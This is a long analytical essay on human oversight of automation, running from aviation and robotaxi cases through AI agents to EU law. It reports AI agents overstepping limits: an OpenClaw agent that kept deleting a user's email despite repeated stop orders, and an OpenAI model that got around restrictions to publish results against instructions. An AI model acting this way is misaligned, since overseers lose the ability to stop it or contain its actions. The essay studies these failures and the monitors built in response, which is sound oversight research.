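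Case reports can't show how often control fails, because they leave out the times when it worked. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen school bus violations by Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week across the United States, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. These figures don't give a violation rate for either group, because Waymo's violations come from one city and its encounters from the whole country, and no figure is given for how many school buses the human drivers encountered.

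Reports also leave out most of the mistakes that someone caught. Investigators rarely examine a flight in which the pilot noticed after ten seconds that the speed was falling and added power. And because investigators know the outcome, they can see which warning mattered, while the people involved had to pick it out from everything else they were watching.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The sky was clear. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

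The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was too high as it neared the airport. Its report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, describes how the pilot tried to descend using the autopilot and an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports what two of the investigators learned about the pilot's expectations.

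| What the pilot did | What he expected | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" | A faster descent with little engine power | Began to climb, because he had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle would go back to controlling speed | The autothrottle went into "hold" mode and left the engines at idle |
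| Let the speed fall while he worked on the descent | The autothrottle would wake up and keep a safe minimum speed | Nothing, because the wake-up feature doesn't work in hold mode |

The automation did not malfunction. Roger Cox, one of the investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added hold mode to give pilots more flexibility. On older aircraft, they had to disengage the autothrottle to make a brief adjustment. A display in front of each pilot showed the word "HOLD" in green, but none of the three noticed it. All three said afterwards that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed of 137 knots.

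The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 and slowed from 169 knots to 109. At 500 feet the speed and height looked about right, but the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. Nobody added power until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots, and by then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

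Expression failed first, when the pilot gave two commands and the aircraft carried out both in ways he did not intend. Awareness failed next, partly because of that mistake. People look less often at whatever they think a machine is handling, especially when busy, and this crew was also setting the flaps and working through a checklist. The means of intervention worked throughout, but the crew used them too late. Cox thinks increasing thrust to its normal setting at 500 feet would have been enough to land. The investigators suspected that each captain thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

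The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes, and the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. Many other 777 pilots misunderstood the autothrottle in the same way. FlightGlobal reports that a government test pilot flying a 787 with a similar system told investigators he hadn't understood the feature either. One Asiana instructor had encountered the problem several times and warned his students about it, including the pilot in the accident, but the company's manuals never included the warning. Most pilots who shared the misunderstanding presumably still landed safely because they watched their speed anyway.

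Lack of practice probably contributed, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Nobody can test that, but the forces on the controls support it. As an aircraft slows, the pilot has to pull harder unless he adjusts the trim to remove the force. This pilot hadn't trimmed, so he was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, and a few more pounds were hard to feel. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline to give its pilots more manual flying, both in training and in normal service.

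The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. Each captain had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, with the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have returned to holding the selected speed if both flight directors had been off at once. The crew turned them off at slightly different times, so the autothrottle did not return to holding that speed.

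Software agents can also change mode as a side effect of another command. When a Claude Code user approves a prompt while auto mode is paused, she may not realise that auto mode resumes and the classifier goes back to checking later commands.

### Who has the last word in flight

The 777's autothrottle yielded when the pilot moved the levers, but a program on the Boeing 737 MAX called MCAS could act against the pilot's commands. Whenever a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing's pilot manuals didn't describe it before the first crash.

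On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up, and seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

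Each of the captain's corrections worked for a few seconds, but he didn't know what he was correcting. Two cockpit switches would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an extra pilot, and had landed safely. Both crews had the same means of intervening, so the flights differed mainly in how aware the crews were of what was happening.

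On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the pilots used the switches they had been told would stop MCAS, the program that was pushing the nose down. The switches also cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The pilots needed that motor to recover, because the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand-operated wheel. They seem to have turned the power back on to get the motor's help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

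Boeing redesigned MCAS so that pilots have final control. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began using in its F-16 fighters in 2014, has saved at least ten pilots by taking control from them. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the student couldn't hear. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he woke up and flew it home.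 The number of rescues doesn't show how often the system takes control needlessly.

When the system overrides a pilot's actions, it rarely goes against what the pilot wants. It activates only at almost the last moment, so that it doesn't interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, and a conscious pilot can override it. Its designers gave staying out of the pilot's way a higher priority than preventing collisions. The off-switch game also supports intervening when the pilot is unconscious, because failing to pull up is then not a decision and gives the machine no information about what the pilot wants.

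In *Automation as alien* (2014), Sheridan, the engineer behind the five stages of supervision, thinks automation should take over, at least to buy time, if a person has a clearly defined window in which to act. But he asks whether designers can define such situations well enough, and how long the automation should wait. His rule suits ground collisions unusually well because a computer can calculate the last safe moment to pull up. MCAS also acted on a calculation, but it relied on a single faulty reading and did not use the captain's repeated corrections to check that reading.

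### A school bus in Austin

Remote assistants for driverless cars usually answer a question or approve a manoeuvre and leave the driving to the car. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in which one wrong word caused a dangerous manoeuvre.

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. Nobody was hurt.

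The car broke the law because it followed the assistant's answer, which was wrong because the assistant didn't recognise what was happening in the street. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why. The assistant might have had a poor view, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. It is also unclear from the preliminary account whether the assistant could have withdrawn the answer once the car began to move.

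The car was uncertain enough to stop and ask, so it could have weighed the answer against its own estimate instead of treating it as final. Suppose it estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would still be about 1 in 13. That risk is too high when waiting takes a minute and passing could kill a child. A second "No" from another assistant would cut it to about 1 in 600 if the two judged independently, but they might not, since both would be looking at the same camera images.

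Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that federal investigators are examining a further case, from 25 March. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 over a software defect that could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. The regulator said most of the violations came after Waymo reported finishing the repair. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

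The car in the January case also stopped and then drove on, but only after a person told it the signals were off. If assistants gave wrong answers in other cases too, changing the driving software might not prevent those cases. The NTSB has not published a probable cause. When it opened the investigation, a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

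### What the companies told a senator

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless or partly supervised vehicles to ask how they use remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises their answers and argues for stricter rules. The report was written by Markey's staff, not by a Senate committee.

Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo said only that its car "can" reject a suggestion, and the Austin case shows that it doesn't always reject bad ones. A car requests help when it can't assess the situation by itself, which is also when it is least able to tell good advice from bad. It might reliably refuse to drive into a wall it can see, but in Austin it had requested help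 with the bus because it couldn't assess the situation.

The companies also gave figures for one-way delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case, where given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 milliseconds | |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 milliseconds | |
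| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | |
| Zoox | | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. A car moving at 35 miles an hour covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it remotely. Tesla lets its assistants steer remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. The delay matters less when an assistant answers a question about a stationary scene, because reading the question and looking at the images probably takes several seconds. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay for this kind of help. Several companies said their vehicles are designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact an assistant in time.

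From what the NTSB has published, the two explanations Markey's staff ask about for the wrong answer in Austin both look unlikely. A slow connection probably didn't cause it, because the car was standing still and the bus had its signals on long enough for several vehicles to pass. The assistant probably didn't lack a US driving licence either, because Waymo's assistants without one work abroad and this one was in Michigan.

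The most important gap is how often assistants intervene, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Suppose assistants give a wrong answer once in every 1,000 questions. A fleet that asks 10,000 questions a day would get ten wrong answers daily, while one that asks 100 would get one about every ten days. Without the number of questions, outsiders can't tell whether the lapse in Austin was rare, or common but usually harmless. They also can't tell how busy the assistants are, which earlier experiments suggest would affect their judgment.

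### An instruction lost from memory

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described how an AI agent had started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock, on a small Mac at home. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She had also told it, "don't action until I tell you to".

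In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says the agent had been working well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. This is her diagnosis, but it fits the experiments on compaction.

Her screenshot shows that when she noticed, at 6:00 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled as a loop that would continue until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it there by killing all the running processes.

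Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) says more than 200, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says "hundreds", and Windows Central says "a huge chunk". ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026) says the agent cleared the inbox indiscriminately, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted" to delete emails. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. All these accounts are based on what Yue wrote, so their agreement on the rest of the story isn't independent confirmation.

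Yue expressed her instruction briefly and clearly. The AI system failed to comply once the instruction disappeared, and the stop messages then failed too. She became aware of the problem within minutes at most, because she happened to be looking at her phone. If she had been asleep, she might not have found out until the next morning.

The posts don't explain why the stop messages had no effect. The agent may not have read them until it finished what it was doing, or it may have read them and carried on. Either way, she sent them through the same channel as her other instructions, so they depended on the agent to read and obey them, whereas killing the processes did not. Storing the instruction outside the conversation, as Tran and colleagues do with corrections, might have prevented the first failure, but it would not have let her stop the agent from her phone.

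Yue's test was sensible, but it misled her. During several weeks on a small inbox, the agent waited as told while the instruction was still in its context. The small inbox never triggered compaction, so the test couldn't show what the agent would do afterward. Asiana's training had a similar gap, because its simulator session demonstrated the autothrottle's wake-up feature but not the situation in which the feature stays off.

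### A long-running model that posted in public

An agent can also ignore an instruction it hasn't lost. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which the company was testing internally. In one test, the model was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around restrictions meant to stop it from posting publicly.

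Here too, the instructions were clear enough, at least on the main point, but the model did not comply. Its persistence contributed to the failure, along with any misjudgment about which of two instructions took priority. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, but this one kept looking for a way past them for an hour and got through.

OpenAI could stop the model and quickly closed the post, but it couldn't take back what the model had published, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

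After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, whereas many earlier safeguards had judged one action at a time. When the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

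Asking the user only when something looks wrong, and showing the steps that led to it, uses their attention better than a prompt before every action. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also benefited from seeing the earlier steps. But the user still has to tell real problems from false alarms, and OpenAI says the first version paused sessions more often than necessary.

The evidence that the monitor works is encouraging but thin. OpenAI reran a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved and says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no figures. It also reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. The company chose which incidents to describe and judged their severity itself.

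### When obedience helps

The cases differ most in what would have happened if the machine had been more obedient.

| Case | What happened to the command | Conditions that failed | Effect of stricter obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asiana 214 | The pilot misunderstood what it would do | Expression, awareness, timely intervention | None, because the aircraft did what its controls were set to do |
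| Boeing 737 MAX | Automation kept undoing it | Compliance, awareness, intervention | Would probably have saved both aircraft |
| F-16 over Arizona | The pilot was unconscious and gave none | Awareness and intervention, until the system stepped in | Waiting for an order would have killed the pilot |
| Austin school bus | The assistant got it wrong and the car obeyed | Awareness | None, because obedience caused the violation |
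| Yue's inbox | The agent lost it | Compliance, intervention | Would have prevented the deletions |
| OpenAI's model | The model followed another instruction | Compliance | Would have kept the results private |

So a designer can't fix all of these failures by making systems obey more strictly or by letting them use more judgement. A car that questioned its assistants' answers more often might have stayed behind the bus, but it would also reject some correct answers and block traffic. An agent allowed to question its user's orders might treat "STOP OPENCLAW" as a mistake.

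Treating orders to stop differently from orders to proceed would avoid some of this conflict. Obeying a mistaken order to stop or wait usually does little harm, so an agent can follow such orders without asking whether the person is right. An order to go ahead with something dangerous deserves more checking. Under this rule, the agent would have stopped deleting Yue's emails, and the Waymo would have stayed where it was until it had better evidence than one "No". The rule doesn't work in an aircraft near the ground, where doing nothing can be fatal.

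A person who stops a system also has to be able to carry on without it. Yue could end every process on her computer and lose nothing more, but the pilots of flight 302 turned off the motor that was pushing the nose down and then couldn't raise the nose by hand. Stopping a coding agent can cause a milder version of their problem. If the developer with the blog had stopped her agent halfway through rewriting the code for the new database, her site might have worked with neither the old database nor the new one.

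## What law and philosophy require of human control

The four conditions concern whether an operator can get what she wants from a system. They don't determine who should be responsible when the result harms someone else, or how much power she should have. Philosophers took up these questions in a debate about weapons, and lawmakers have since written rules for civilian AI that partly answer them.

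By the mid-2010s, campaigners and many governments agreed that weapons that can choose their own targets should stay under "meaningful human control", but few could say what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the term precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argue that a person's presence isn't enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but has too little information and too few options to control it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports the same criticism of rules that require only an operator somewhere "in the kill chain", the series of steps that leads to an attack.

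### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's, so the process isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapt both requirements to it.

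The first requirement, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. This depends on how it would behave if the reasons or facts were different. One image classifier, for example, correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in its photographs, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the difference between the animals.

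Tracking doesn't require the operator to do anything while the system runs. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers have traditionally judged control by the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking depends on how closely the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons. Those people may be designers or legislators as well as operators, and their reasons may be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is under her control and she is to blame.

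Tracing requires that at least one person who helped design, deploy or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. Pilots can't inspect everything, so designers must make such checks reasonably easy.

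### One goal and an empty chair

Suppose the developer with the blog asks the agent in one sentence to move the site to PostgreSQL, then goes away for the weekend. The agent finds the comments from closed accounts and discovers that some of those readers had asked the site to erase what they wrote. It leaves out their comments, copies the others, and keeps the old database in case she disagrees. If no one had asked for erasure, it would have copied everything.

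The agent passes the tracking test, at least on this point. It responded to the developer's interest in a complete blog and the readers' interest in privacy, and would have acted differently if the facts had been different. The developer's absence doesn't change this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time.

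Tracing may still fail if nobody both understands the agent and expects to answer for it. Suppose she could not have learned from the settings or documentation that the agent could read her readers' requests and decide what to do with their data. The engineers who built the agent know that it can, but they assume that each user is responsible for what it does on her own site. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the military, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

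This gap matters even if the weekend goes well. Tracing partly serves to identify who is to blame after an accident, but it also ensures that someone is able and motivated to prevent one. The next site might hold medical records, and again nobody would have thought about what the agent should do with them.

The developer could close the gap before she leaves, if the company gave her the means. She could find out which data the agent can access, test it on a copy of the site, and accept that her readers may complain to her. She would then be in control in this sense even while away, whereas someone who watched the activity log all weekend without understanding it would not be.

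Tracking reasons also differs from complying with instructions. The Waymo car that accepted its assistant's wrong answer followed an instruction, but it didn't respond to the reason the law makes drivers wait for a school bus. An agent can also track reasons that nobody put into an instruction, as this one did with the comments.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how responsive a system must be depends on the setting, so a healthcare robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They add that people can make a system easier to control by changing its surroundings. A self-driving car that deals badly with cyclists might remain under control if it had a lane to itself. Running a coding agent on a copy of a project similarly makes the agent easier to control.

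### When reasons don't settle the choice

Tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons point to one best action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that they often don't. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

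A coding agent makes smaller choices of this kind all the time, such as between code that is easy to read and code that runs faster. If the operator's reasons favour neither, tracking those reasons more accurately won't help the agent choose.

Kozlovski considers three ways to decide what a system should track and finds that none solves this problem. Designers could have it track only good reasons, so that a car would not drive over a neighbour's flower bed if the motive were revenge. But good reasons may not settle a choice, as with the two careers. Designers could also limit the reasons a system considers, for instance by forbidding a car to judge its passenger's destination, but the remaining reasons may still leave the choice open. The third proposal gives longer-term reasons, such as safety, priority over more immediate ones. This could settle every choice if each reason had a numerical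 score, but it's doubtful that anyone could score a career in music and a career in law on one scale.

One reply is that tracking doesn't require a single right answer. A system still responds to reasons if it picks an option they allow and would reject the options they rule out. This seems right when the system is choosing between two acceptable ways to write a function.

This reasoning is less convincing for choosing a career. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and shape their own lives by doing so. A machine that chose a legal career for someone would take away that opportunity, even if the choice was reasonable. On this view, an agent should leave its operator the open choices she would regard as hers and settle the others itself. The agent still has to know which choices those are, and the comments in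 the blog migration show how easily it could get this wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that moves a blog would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples below are invented.

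| What the overseer must be able to do | Example with a system that ranks job applicants |
| --- | --- |
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | She knows it handles career breaks badly, and notices when it ranks every parent near the bottom |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | She reads some applications before looking at their ranks |
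| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews an applicant it rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | She halts it before it emails the rejections, and no half-finished batch goes out |

Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. As it stood in May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 26* required deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers also had to suspend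 a system if they had reason to think it posed certain serious risks. Neither article requires the overseer to catch a given share of mistakes.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must check it separately. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though mistakes there can deprive people of their liberty.

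None of the Article 14 duties applies yet. Those for many stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to postpone them. The EU said that late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation.

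The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### The American standard for weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems. The US Defense Department, now known as the Department of War, set its own standard in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that no single level is right for every weapon and situation.

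"Judgment" is a looser requirement than the abilities in Article 14. A commander might exercise it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to send a weapon, which could then select individual targets without further approval. Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system while it runs and can stop it. The American wording suits a missile defence system that has only seconds to react, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a commander has exercised too little judgment.

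Scholars disagree about whether judgment in advance is enough for human control. Some argue that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep control if they follow procedures like NATO's for planning attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control needn't involve a last-moment decision, but doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war where it would be used, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Commanders may be unable to judge these things even if they are required to consider them.

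A decision made in advance also depends on tests of the weapon. Richard and colleagues argue that test results support a decision to use a system only if there is a sound argument that it will behave in the field as it did in the test. AI agents weaken that argument because they can choose their own sources and change over time. The researchers suggest giving test evidence an expiry date, so commanders would have to keep renewing the decision to use the system.

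### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green criticizes oversight rules more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight such policies expect. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. He argues that the rules also do harm, because officials can defend a faulty or unjust system by pointing to the person who checks it. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit their case to public review.

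An overseer can also end up taking the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Kozlovski discusses an imaginary manager, Herbert, who has the final say over hiring. An accredited computer system advises him to reject an applicant called April, and he does so. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it. It gives no reasons, so he can't explain why it ranked April low, and the decision doesn't reflect any prejudice of his own. It would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination, even though he formally made the decision.

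In real cases, the operator may be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but the job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and research on vigilance had long shown that people do this badly. Elish's idea can apply even to an operator who is at fault, as long as her share of the blame is greater than her share of the control.

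The best defence of oversight rules is that regulators can use them to keep bad systems out of use. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. If tests show that they can't, the provider has not met the requirement, and a deployer can't fix that by assigning a reviewer in name only. Green's evidence would then help regulators enforce the law.

The way the Act divides its duties should also give overseers some protection. An employee whose company gave her no training, or no authority to reverse a decision, could point out that the company had broken its obligations. Scrapping the rules wouldn't bring in Green's alternative. Some organisations would stop paying anyone to check decisions, and a rejected applicant might find no one with the power to reconsider.

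This defence is good, but it works only if someone measures how well overseers perform. Article 14 sets no minimum level of performance, and the standards that might set one are late. The paid testers who refused about one dangerous command in seven had the formal power to refuse the rest, so a regulator who checked only for an approval button would have found nothing wrong.

### Who sets limits on whom

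Operators work within limits that others have set. Suppose a town council uses an agent to process building permits. The company that built the agent prevents it from sending passwords to outside services. The council lets it read case files but not make payments, and requires an official to sign every decision. The official using it tells it to draft letters but not send them. Each can restrict the agent further, but can't permit what a higher level has forbidden.

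Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe how organisations can set such limits. They distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is what it can see and change. An agent that scans new laws and writes briefings can run unattended because it only reads its sources, while one that updates official records may need a person to order each step. They argue that when people have fewer chances to correct an agent's mistakes, the agent should have less power to make serious ones. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with worked examples and don't measure how much to restrict an agent at each level of autonomy.

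They also distinguish two ways to bring a person back in. At a checkpoint, the agent always stops at a step someone chose in advance. With escalation, the agent stops when it judges that it needs help. The council's signature rule is a checkpoint, so it works even if the agent is confidently wrong. Escalation takes less of the official's time, but she depends on the agent to recognise the cases it can't handle. The council can also have the agent write pending entries, which an official can change before they become final.

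The first reason to limit operators' control is that they make mistakes. In an example Kozlovski discusses, Lucy takes manual control of her self-driving car and fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back. Operators can also misuse a system on purpose, as a driver would by running over a neighbour's flowers out of spite. Their orders often put other people at risk, and although Lucy can accept a danger to herself, she can't accept it on behalf of a pedestrian.

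One argument for giving operators the last word is that it's unfair to hold someone responsible for an action she couldn't prevent. Operators may also know things that the people who set the limits didn't. For example, the 737 MAX pilots who fought MCAS, the automated system that pushed the plane's nose down, could feel that something was wrong. A third argument is based on consent. If a developer is willing to risk her own blog for a quick result, a company in another country has little standing to forbid it.

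Asking who would be harmed helps to decide most of these cases, but not all of them. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The child would be harmed, but few people would want a car that refuses to go. A car that judged its passengers' reasons for travelling would need to know a lot about their lives, and its maker would gain power over them that nobody had agreed to. Limits are easier to justify when the harm is serious and physical, and when the people setting them can describe the forbidden action in advance.

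Whoever has the final say over an action should be responsible for it. If Lucy's car overrides her and swerves into a cyclist, the car's maker should answer for the crash. Otherwise the company would have the power to decide, and Lucy would take the blame. Operators also need to know the limits of their control beforehand, because someone who relies on an override that doesn't work may be in more danger than someone who knows she has none.

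### Regulating the controls on the screen

A right to overrule an agent is of little use if the interface offers no way to do it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose that governments regulate what users of agents see and can click on. Several countries already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, and European privacy law led websites to add consent controls. Such rules can also force changes to the agent itself, since a pause button works only if the agent can pause.

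The researchers examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six kinds of control that a law could require.

| Control | What it offers the user | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A step-by-step account of what the agent is doing and why | The stated reasoning may not match the real process, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Interruption and takeover | A way to pause the agent or do the task oneself | Some actions may already be under way |
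| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites such as banks, where the agent also collects less information | People can watch without paying attention |
| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | The agent may misread a vague rule, and a malicious rule could switch off safeguards |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has inferred about the user | A company can hide the option deep in a menu |
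| Sandbox status | A view of the closed-off environment in which the agent runs, and of any leaks from it | A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe |

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with controls that companies have little commercial reason to offer. Many companies already show an agent's reasoning because users like to see it, but few report whether a sandbox is still secure. The researchers also want governments to learn from the rules against "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. They suggest testing how new rules affect users, because a well-meant requirement can backfire.

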